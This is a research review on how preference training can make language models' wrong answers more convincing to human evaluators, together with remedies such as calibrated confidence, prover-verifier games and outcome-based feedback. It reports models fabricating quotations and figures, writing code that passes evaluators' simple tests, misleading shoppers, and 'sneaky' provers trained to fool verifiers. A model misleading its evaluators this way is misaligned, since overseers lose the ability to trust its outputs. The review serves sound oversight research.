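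There is even less evidence about detail. To find out whether preference training makes detail a less useful cue, researchers would need to count the names, dates and figures in a model's right and wrong answers to the same questions before and after training. No published study seems to have done this.

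## Do people accept more wrong answers after preference training?

People accepted more wrong answers after preference training in the one experiment that tested this directly. Wen and colleagues trained models on a reading task and a programming task, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, although the models became no more accurate. People also got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a greater willingness to say "right" doesn't fully explain the rise. However, during training, the reading model didn't see most of the text it was answering questions about. When critics restored the text and made some other changes, training made the model much more accurate. The critics didn't test people, so the size of the effect in ordinary preference training is still unknown.

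### The before-and-after experiment

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They kept two options for each question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an option and wrote an argument for it. For the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem.

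Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. A Llama 2 model first learned to imitate 531 example answers and arguments, and a DeepSeek model learned to imitate 2,148 programs. The researchers then trained each model further with PPO and compared it with its earlier version to isolate the effect of training for reward.

They used three rewards:

- The task-specific reward model for the reading task learned from people's verdicts on 8,525 answers with arguments.
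- The general reward model for the reading task learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena.
- The programming reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated a hurried evaluator.

Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code on their own tests. The researchers had hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, then dropped those who did badly in a training phase, for example by agreeing with the model blindly, so the remaining evaluators were probably more careful than average. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had written an answer.

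Evaluators rated their confidence that an answer was correct at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Ratings above 50% counted as acceptance, so "not sure" counted as rejection. The table shows the results before and after training for reward.

| Setting | Change in approval (points) | Verdicts that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
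| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4, so a developer who relied on these evaluators would have wrongly concluded that the answers had improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

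After preference training, error rates on the reading task rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward and 76% with the general reward. In programming, they rose for 90%. The statistical evidence is strong for the reading task (p = 0.003 with either reward) but borderline for programming (p = 0.049), which had only ten evaluators.

Evaluators didn't put in less effort either. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

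Each false positive rate comes from about 100 questions, so the rates are imprecise. If one person judged each answer, the margin of error on each increase is roughly 13 percentage points either way.

### Did training only remove the obvious errors?

A selection effect alone can raise the false positive rate. In the earlier example of polished answers, correcting 20 unpolished errors raised the rate from 40% to 80%, although the remaining errors hadn't changed.

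To limit this effect, Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions got wrong. In the example, that leaves 20 questions. The reader accepts 80% of the wrong answers to them both before and after training, so the false positive rate no longer rises.

This safeguard works best on the reading task. Each question had only one wrong option, so both versions gave the same wrong answer and only their arguments differed. If people accepted one version's answer more often, its argument was probably the reason.

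On the programming task, two wrong programs for the same problem can contain different mistakes. Training could create a selection effect within a single program by removing a mistake that evaluators often notice and leaving a deeper one. The reward encouraged this because it required a program to pass only the simplest tests. Evaluators often looked first for lines likely to fail in unusual cases, such as by reading past the end of a list, and the trained model wrote fewer such lines.

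But some of the more convincing programs were further from correct. In one case, the earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the trained version's passed 26.8%. The evaluator needed one test to find that the earlier version's program was wrong, but the trained version's program passed every test the evaluator wrote.

### Did people just say "right" more often?

Approval rose in all three settings, so evaluators may have become more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Their criterion would then have shifted while their sensitivity stayed the same. To test this, we need to know how often they accepted right answers, which we can estimate from the published changes in approval and error.

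Let p be the share of answers that are right, H the share of right answers that people accept, and F the share of wrong answers they accept. Approval, A, includes accepted answers of both kinds. The evaluation error rate, E, includes rejected right answers and accepted wrong ones:

A = pH + (1−p)F

E = p(1−H) + (1−p)F

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives A − E = 2pH − p, and adding them gives A + E = p + 2(1−p)F. If training leaves p unchanged, the changes in H and F are

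ΔH = (ΔA − ΔE) / 2p

ΔF = (ΔA + ΔE) / 2(1−p)

The values of p come from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who later re-examined the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They put the reading model's accuracy at about 52% before training and 50% afterwards, and measured 35% for the programming model before training. With p = 0.5 and the general reward, acceptance of right answers rose by (9.4 − 7.4)/1 = 2.0 points and acceptance of wrong answers by (9.4 + 7.4)/1 = 16.8 points. The next table gives the estimates for all three settings, in percentage points except for the last column.

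| Setting | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Measured rise where both versions were wrong | Extra wrong answers accepted per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | −9.6 | +21.6 | +24.1 | 11 |
| Reading, general reward | +2.0 | +16.8 | +23.5 | 8 |
| Programming | −0.1 | +22.1 | +18.3 | 14 |

After preference training, people's acceptance of wrong answers rose sharply, while their acceptance of right answers hardly rose at all. Sensitivity therefore fell in all three settings. If people had only become more willing to say "right", acceptance would have risen by a similar amount for both kinds of answer.

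The calculation is approximate because it treats accuracy as constant. With the general reward, allowing for the 1.8-point fall in accuracy changes the result by less than a point. A different value of p would change the size of the estimates but not their direction. The fall of 9.6 points in the first row could be chance, given how few answers people judged. The estimates also rely on the same verdicts as the measured rates, so they don't independently confirm those rates.

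The way the researchers counted "not sure" doesn't explain the result either. After preference training, readers more often accepted wrong answers with 100% confidence, so the new mistakes weren't all borderline cases. Programmers mostly moved to 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew how hard the problems were.

### How the wrong answers changed

On the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. In one example from Wen and colleagues, about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, both versions chose the same wrong answer. The earlier version argued for it in general terms, while the trained version presented what looked like quotations from the passage, with precise figures for the economic gains to Britain and Australia. The researchers classify these figures as fabricated, but the evaluator cited them as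 a reason to agree.

The trained version's arguments were also more consistent. The earlier version sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. The trained version's reasoning mistakes, such as subtle confusion about what caused what, were usually harder to see.

After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (short named blocks that divide a program into steps) and more complicated branches and loops. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on tests. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the earlier version's typically failed the first.

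The two tasks therefore point to different explanations. In the reading task, wrong answers took on some surface features of right ones, including apparent quotations, exact figures and a consistent line of argument. In the programming task, the programs looked less polished, so polish can't explain why people accepted more errors. That happened because the programs became harder to check by reading and better at passing simple tests.

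Neither explanation is based on a measurement of cues. Wen and colleagues didn't count how often right answers contained the same quotations or figures, so we can't calculate whether these cues lost validity. They also used evaluators' comments to explain the mistakes, but people don't always know what influenced them.

Wen and colleagues also looked for signs of the errors inside the programming model. Other researchers had trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to detect a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, and it worked almost perfectly (AUC 0.993). When Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on their own model's wrong programs, it did little better than guessing. A detector that catches planted deception may thus miss errors that become convincing through ordinary reward. One possible reason is that the model had no internal sign of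 wrongdoing to detect, since nobody had trained it to sabotage anything.

### What happened when the reward was correctness?

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right option and the programming model only for passing every test in the benchmark. Evaluators then judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness rose on both tasks, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the original increase.

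The control still didn't give evaluators better arguments. Training didn't reward the reading model's explanations, so they were generally unconvincing and evaluators often chose "not sure". Counting "not sure" as a rejection helped keep the false positive rate down but also lowered approval of right answers. In programming, where the reward applied to the whole program, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

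### The missing stories

Chandna and colleagues set out to build on the experiment but became suspicious when their trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published pre-PPO model chose B on 88.5% of questions. The model seemed to pick a letter and then argue for it.

Chandna and colleagues traced the behaviour to the training code. During PPO, the model saw only the first 482 tokens of each passage, less than a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that about 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. With so much of the text missing, the model could usually do no better than guess.

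The reward models had even less information. Their input included the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. Without the story, they had no way to distinguish an invented quotation from a real one, so a persuasive argument for the wrong answer could receive as high a reward as one for the right answer. Wen and colleagues' appendix lists these inputs but doesn't explain why the story was missing. The human evaluators did have the story, so their mistakes were real, but they were judging a model whose training had barely rewarded correct answers.

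To test how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward: the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switching from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 because such long texts didn't fit in Llama 2. They also instructed the model to reason before choosing an answer, and changed the reward model's instructions. With these changes, both the reward and accuracy rose during training, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%.

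In a further run, they kept the new model and instructions but again left out part of the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement had come from including the full story. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. Either the newer model or the new instructions had been enough to remove it, which suggests that the pattern depends on details of the setup.

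These results don't show that people would have caught more errors, because Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three settings, changed several things at once and had no human evaluators. The remaining wrong answers might still have become more convincing, but better accuracy could outweigh that. Suppose readers accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, as with the original general reward. If accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, they would accept about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 24.

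The programming setting has milder problems. The experiment cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense code. Chandna and colleagues think this could explain part of the effect, but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of it.

### How realistic was the training?

In their reply to the critique, Wen and colleagues accepted this description of the training but did not agree that it was a mistake. They said common training software often cuts off long texts, and developers with less computing power than the leading companies may still have this problem. They left the story out of the reward model's input to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. Although they knew the rewards had flaws, they never instructed the model to mislead anyone or rewarded it specifically for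 doing so.

Chandna and colleagues object that this setup made misleading people almost the only way to earn more reward, whereas a developer would normally treat the missing text as a bug. They add that in the earlier research that the reward model was based on, judges who couldn't read the whole story had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

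The evaluators' results partly support the reply. Even before PPO, people who had the passage and three minutes were wrong 41% to 43% of the time on the reading task, compared with about 50% for guessing. Ratings from such people would contain little information about correctness. But the task-specific reward model was trained on data from people who had no time limit. The raters' lack of time also doesn't explain why the model wasn't given the passage, since someone who asks a chatbot about a document usually provides it.

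The reading results are therefore best taken as evidence of what happens when the model can't work out the right answer and the reward can't detect it. This happens in practice, for example with obscure dates that no rater looks up, but the experiment is a poor guide to questions the model could learn to answer. The programming result is more relevant to ordinary training because its reward depended partly on whether the program worked, but it comes from ten students and one small model.

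### Solutions trained to be right or to fool people

Training methods other than preference training can also make answers harder to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school maths problems and had people check the solutions under time pressure. When the reward depended only on the final answer, accuracy rose, but people found the solutions harder to evaluate than those the model wrote before this training. The starting model had learned from mathematics written by people, and the trained model's solutions looked very different.

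This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' programming control, in which people's confidence became more reliable after training on true correctness. A difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. Programmers could run the code, and a program earned the reward only if every part of it worked. Readers of a maths solution had to follow the steps, but the reward depended only on the final answer.

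Kirchner and colleagues also trained a "sneaky" version of the model, rewarding it for wrong solutions that a smaller model accepted as correct. As training went on, the flaws in its solutions became subtler and people judged them less accurately. No person had rated solutions during this training, so people also tended to miss the kinds of errors that the smaller model missed. This makes it more plausible that, as Wen and colleagues propose, exploiting a reward model can also mislead people. But Kirchner and colleagues rewarded deception on purpose, so their result doesn't show how often deception arises when developers reward helpful answers.

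### Training for persuasion

The largest human experiments on related training measured changes of opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in Britain to discuss political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers also assessed the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims, using a language model with web search whose ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

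In one method that resembles preference training, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. With open Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the same models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points but didn't clearly increase persuasion.

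Hackenburg and colleagues found a larger difference between two versions of GPT-4o that they believe were the same size. The version from March 2025 was 3.50 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI had changed its training between the two versions, but its methods aren't public, so we can't attribute the difference to human preferences.

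People seem to have been persuaded by the amount of information rather than by false claims. Each extra factual claim in a conversation went with about 0.30 points more persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its accuracy fell by another 2.51 points, but it became no more persuasive. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

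Detail therefore made the models more persuasive while their claims became less accurate. Liang and colleagues also found that customers' satisfaction in the simulated shop increased along with misleading language. But participants in the persuasion experiments never judged whether a claim was true. Most of the claims were accurate, and those may have been the ones that changed people's minds. The experiments show that rewarding models for influencing people can make their claims less accurate, but not that people became worse at spotting errors.

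### Training for warmth

A friendly tone could also make people trust wrong answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content the same. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten responses, using supervised fine-tuning rather than human preferences as a reward.

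The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general trivia. The average gap grew to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief.

Several checks suggest that warmth caused the extra errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, and accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved. The warm models' responses were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only to 6.99 points. Most of the models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't lost general ability.

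This study didn't test whether readers accepted more of the warm models' mistakes. Its human participants only confirmed that the responses seemed warmer and checked the automatic scoring of answers. If readers take warmth as a sign of reliability, they would trust these models more than the original ones when they should trust them less. The results don't show whether warmth would also mislead a reader trying to tell one model's right answers from its wrong ones, because the study doesn't report whether the wrong answers are as warm as the right ones.

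## Can training make an answer's wording informative again?

Training can make a model's wording informative again, at least on questions whose answers the developer already knows. In one small test, people accepted 76% of a model's wrong answers before such training and 41% afterwards, and they still accepted right answers about as often. Other methods have made models' stated confidence more reliable, but researchers have tested only some of them on human readers. Nobody seems to have tested whether the improvement survives later training for approval.

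### Scoring stated confidence

When the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, a lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model knows, and "I don't know" earns as little as a mistake. The model therefore gains nothing by stating its doubts. A proper scoring rule gives it a reason to state them, because it scores stated probabilities so that the true probability gets the best score on average. A common one is the Brier score, (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

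Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on some type of question. If it states a confidence of q, its average Brier score is

0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q² = (q − 0.6)² + 0.24

The score is lowest, at 0.24, when the model says 60%. Claiming certainty raises it to 0.40.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the usual reward for correctness:

reward = a − (q − a)²

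If the Brier score were the only reward, a model could score perfectly by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. The correctness term closes this loophole. When the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right, p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore gets an average reward of 0.36, one with an 80% chance gets 0.64, and a deliberately wrong one gets 0. The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

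This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score penalizes a model by −ln of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and that penalty has no upper limit. If it replaces the Brier score, a calibrated answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is lower than the reward for the deliberately wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason for doubt. It wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence figure. The table compares it with a model rewarded only for correctness, which had to state its confidence when tested.

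| Test and reward | Accuracy | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Similar questions, with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Six other tests, correctness only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Six other tests, with Brier score | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model's stated confidence did not help tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Yet the probabilities it assigned internally to the words of its answers did, with an AUC of 0.72 on the similar questions. The Brier reward therefore seems to have trained models to express in their text information they already had internally. Instructions alone achieved much less. When the researchers told the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on the similar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

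Damani and colleagues didn't test human readers. Readers would probably use the model's confidence figures, as participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study used confidence expressed in words. But a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question.

Later papers try to improve on this reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that such training learns only from the confidence figures the model already produces. If every sampled answer comes with 95% confidence, training cannot reinforce a figure of 60%, even when 60% would have earned a higher reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as its final figure.

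### Calibrating a whole paragraph

A single confidence figure doesn't suit a paragraph that contains a dozen claims, so Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, define calibration by the predictions readers make from the text. Someone reads the paragraph, then assigns a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The model is calibrated if those probabilities match how often the answers are right.

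The researchers had Llama 2 7B write several paragraphs on the same topic. Another language model merged them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If nine paragraphs out of ten named the same band, for example, the merged version might give that claim 90% confidence. They fine-tuned Llama on these merged paragraphs, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. A model standing in for the reader used Llama's paragraph to forecast the answer to a question, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. This reward discourages deliberately wrong paragraphs, because they would lead the reader to give the right answer almost no probability, which earns the lowest reward.

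People then read paragraphs about trivia questions and made their own forecasts.

| Training | Readers' accuracy | Readers' calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for factual accuracy only | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Merged paragraphs | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Merged paragraphs, then reader-based reward | 60.1% | 0.116 |

In the first row, accuracy and calibration error add up to 100%, so readers were almost completely confident in everything. This is partly because the instructions told them to ignore what they already knew, which left them no reason to doubt text without hedges. In the other two rows, many confidence statements were plain percentages that readers could copy. The experiment therefore shows that readers can use calibrated statements, but it is weaker evidence of how they would weigh those statements against their own knowledge.

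The method also worked on unfamiliar material, though less well. With a language model as the reader, calibration error was 0.21 on science exam questions and 0.34 on biomedical ones, compared with 0.44 and 0.62 for the model trained only for accuracy. In a short biography of the Formula One engineer Rory Byrne, the calibrated model assigned 75% confidence to the claim that he had been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and 50% to the claim that he had designed cars for Williams, Benetton and Lotus.

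The calibrated model's biographical claims were true more often (47%, compared with 40%), partly because they tended to be less precise. Band and colleagues count these as correct, but vaguer claims also give readers less to check.

### Training against a simulated listener

Tone and detail also convey confidence, without any explicit statement. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models to use all of these cues more informatively. They generated ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model, the listener, decided whether to accept each one. The researchers had blanked out the answer itself, so the listener had to judge by the rest of the wording. They then ranked the possible results:

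1. The listener accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one.
2. The listener rejected a right answer.
3. The listener accepted a wrong answer.

They used DPO to train the models to prefer answers with better results. Developers use the same algorithm for ordinary preference training, but here an answer key helped determine which answer was preferred. DPO therefore doesn't have to make wrong answers more convincing.

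Five people judged answers from a small Mistral model before and after this training. The analysis left out questions they knew the answer to.

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 31 | 6 | 32 | 10 | 0.3 |
| After | 30 | 7 | 17 | 24 | 1.1 |

People accepted 41% of wrong answers, down from 76%, but still accepted over 80% of right ones, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. Nobody had taught them to read the answers differently, so the cues had probably become more valid.

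Some of the improvement may come from the model declining to answer. In a separate automatic test, the trained model declined 25% of questions, up from 1%, and people need no skill to reject "I don't know". The original model did much worse on those questions than on the others, so the trained model mostly declined when it should have.

The Mistral model had not been through preference training, so the human test doesn't show that the method can repair damage from such training. But with the simulated listener, the method also worked on chat versions of three models, raising AUC by about 0.13 on average. Training for correctness alone, without a listener, helped much less.

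The trained model's answers contained more hedging when they were wrong and more detail when they were right. They could also be rude. When asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, the model answered December with 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike this tone. A developer who trains for users' approval therefore has a reason to remove it.

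### Confidence for each claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained models to list the claims they planned to make, each with a confidence figure, before writing the final answer. A program checked each claim against web search results. Another model then corrected the figures, giving high confidence to supported claims, about 50% to inconclusive ones and close to 0% to unsupported ones. Liu and Wang used DPO to train the model to prefer the corrected list to the original. Both lists contained the same claims, so the model could learn only about confidence from the comparison.

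A final stage rewarded accuracy. The model lost 0.6 points for every claim it made and gained 1 point for each true one, so a claim was worth including only if it was more than 60% likely to be true. The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The original model's answers didn't include confidence statements, so its AUC is calculated from its internal probabilities.

| Test | True claims | AUC |
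|---|---|---|
| LongFact, before | 74.5% | 0.591 |
| LongFact, after | 90.2% | 0.669 |
| Biographies, before | 45.7% | 0.691 |
| Biographies, after | 65.9% | 0.676 |

Accuracy rose a lot on both tests. The confidence figures separated true claims from false ones better than the original probabilities did on LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers, but not on the other test. A developer can drop claims below a chosen level of confidence and show the figures beside the rest. Liu and Wang didn't test whether readers who see these figures catch more of the remaining errors.

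### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

Any such figure can be only as good as the model's ability to predict its own accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. On topics left out of training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73.

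These two figures aren't fully comparable, because the models stated their confidence in words before training, while the researchers used a probe to read it from the models' internal state afterward. The increase therefore combines the effects of training and of the new way of measuring confidence, and it doesn't show that the models' wording improved. The additional training also left the models unable to answer questions, so a developer would have to run the predictor separately and add its figure to the answer.

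The models' predictions followed their actual accuracy on test questions that closely resembled the training questions, but on other questions they followed consistency, or how strongly a model favoured one option over the rest. On medical questions, for example, one Qwen model's predictions correlated 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It was badly overconfident when it reliably chose the same wrong option.

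Consistency is often a good clue that an answer is correct, because a capable model usually settles on an answer for good reason. But if a model has firmly learned that the Suez Canal opened in 1871 rather than 1869, it will give the wrong date every time. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model. Huang and colleagues found many more confident errors after post-training, so post-training may make these errors more common.

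### Answers that are easier to check

Training can also help readers check an answer's content, so that they depend less on its surface. Kirchner and colleagues used a method with this aim, called a prover-verifier game, in which a large model (the prover) writes solutions to maths problems and a smaller one (the verifier) scores how convincing they are. Their sneaky model, which learned to write convincing wrong solutions, was part of this game.

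In each round, the researchers first trained a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds. They then trained the prover in two roles, set by the prompt. They rewarded it in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that did. Later verifiers thus learned from increasingly subtle errors, and helpful solutions had to be clear enough for a weaker model to check.

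Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over successive rounds, they judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before training, and many more of them were correct.

However, a model rewarded only for correct final answers solved even more problems, though its solutions became longer and largely unintelligible late in training. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy a model gives up to stay understandable a "legibility tax". They suggest that a developer might avoid this loss by letting the model reason in whatever way works best, then write a separate proof for the reader.

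The verifier also has to be the right size. Verifiers trained with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power worked well. Much smaller verifiers made training unstable, and the resulting solutions were weak and unclear. A verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard for people to follow, perhaps because a verifier that capable doesn't need every step explained.

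### Feedback after the outcome

Customers in the simulated shop rated the assistant before they found out whether a product had the feature they wanted. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy in a similar shop by showing customers the outcome of their decision before they gave a rating. A language model played the customer and simulated what happened after each purchase.

The researchers scored each customer's outcome from −1 to 1. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one. When customers gave ratings immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the average outcome fell below zero. When they gave ratings after seeing the outcome, both satisfaction and the average outcome rose, and the latter ended above zero.

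In one scenario, a customer wanted an 8K television, but none of the three on offer had that resolution. The model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the model trained on later ratings said that none did. Liang and colleagues found similar results with restaurant recommendations and advice on courses. People in an online study also made better choices with the model trained on later ratings and were more satisfied.

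The remedy works because the assistant can't change the simulated outcome by describing a product more attractively, even if the simulation contains mistakes. But a simulation can confirm a mistake that the assistant shares. If the simulation and the assistant have both learned the wrong date for the canal's opening, 1871, the customer will seem to have received good advice.

### Would approval training undo the improvement?

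A developer might calibrate a model's wording and then train the model for approval. If raters still prefer confident answers, the new cue could lose its value just as the old ones may have. The Brier reward shows how this might happen. Suppose raters add a bonus of b × q for stated confidence, whether or not the answer is right:

reward = a − (q − a)² + bq

The best confidence to state is then p + b/2, up to a maximum of 100%.

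| True chance of being right | No bonus | b = 0.2 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

A small bonus raises every stated figure by the same amount, up to a maximum of 100%. A reader who knows about the inflation can still tell doubtful answers from fairly safe ones, but answers with a 90% chance of being right look certain. A large bonus makes all three kinds of answer look the same. If the developer drops the Brier score altogether, any bonus makes 100% the best figure to state every time.

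Confidence can also rise without human raters. Liu and Wang rewarded accuracy and calibration together instead of in separate stages, and about 95% of the model's confidence figures ended up above 90%. As training made more claims true, high confidence became a safe default. If 84% of claims are true, stating 95% confidence in every one gives an average Brier score of 0.147, only slightly worse than the 0.134 for stating 84%.

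Liu and Wang prevented this by calibrating first and then excluding the confidence figures from the accuracy reward. AUC on one test rose slightly during the accuracy stage, from 0.648 to 0.667. A developer could try the same during approval training, but only if confidence appears as a separate figure, because tone and detail run through the whole answer and can't be excluded. The developer could also calibrate after approval training, or correct the reward model's bias against hedging before it.

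In a harsher test using the prover-verifier game, Kirchner and colleagues trained provers only to raise the verifier's score, with no reward for being right. They counted an attack as successful if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Attacks succeeded against small verifiers from the early rounds, but failed throughout the test against verifiers that had trained on several rounds of sneaky solutions and against larger verifiers after a single round. A judge with enough practice on convincing errors may therefore keep approval tied to correctness for longer, but human raters seldom get such practice.

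### When nobody knows the answer

Most of these methods need an answer key during training. Liu and Wang replaced it with web searches, which cover far more questions but can't settle a claim that the web doesn't mention or gets wrong. Feedback collected after the outcome is known works only for decisions with visible results, such as purchases.

The first step in Band and colleagues' method is the main exception. The merged paragraphs reflected how often the model repeated a claim, so the researchers didn't need to know which claims were true. That step accounts for most of the improvement in readers' calibration. The paragraphs came from a base model, though, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a post-trained model's answers may vary too little for this to work equally well. The method also can't catch an error that the model repeats every time.

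Developers can instead train a model on questions they have answers to and hope that the habit carries over to other questions, but it does so only partly. Damani and colleagues' model was much less well calibrated on questions unlike those in training, and Yax and colleagues' models fell back on consistency. The researchers still needed an answer key to measure the error on these less familiar questions. On questions that nobody can answer yet, a developer can't tell whether answers marked "70% sure" are right seven times out of ten, and on disputes about values there may be no fact to check the figure against.

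## Can outside checks or practice help readers spot errors?

Outside checks can help readers spot errors, but the benefits in experiments have mostly been modest, and some aids led people to accept more wrong answers. Evidence that readers can examine themselves, such as a quotation from a web page, has worked better than a second model's verdict. General warnings can make people reject right answers along with wrong ones. Because these remedies don't change the model's prose, they could help even where training has made wrong answers look just like right ones.

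### Sources and quotations

A link exposes an error only if the reader opens it and notices that the page contradicts the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from an imaginary chatbot called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, and Theta was wrong half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

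| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Links | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Links helped people reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. With links, people rejected wrong answers 10 points more often when there was no explanation, but only 6 points more often when there was one. Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the smaller figure is probably closer to ordinary use.

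Participants accepted most of the wrong answers in every condition, partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. They also opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. Participants rejected 37.0% of wrong answers when they opened a link and 24.2% when they had links but opened none. More careful people may have opened more links, which would explain some of that difference.

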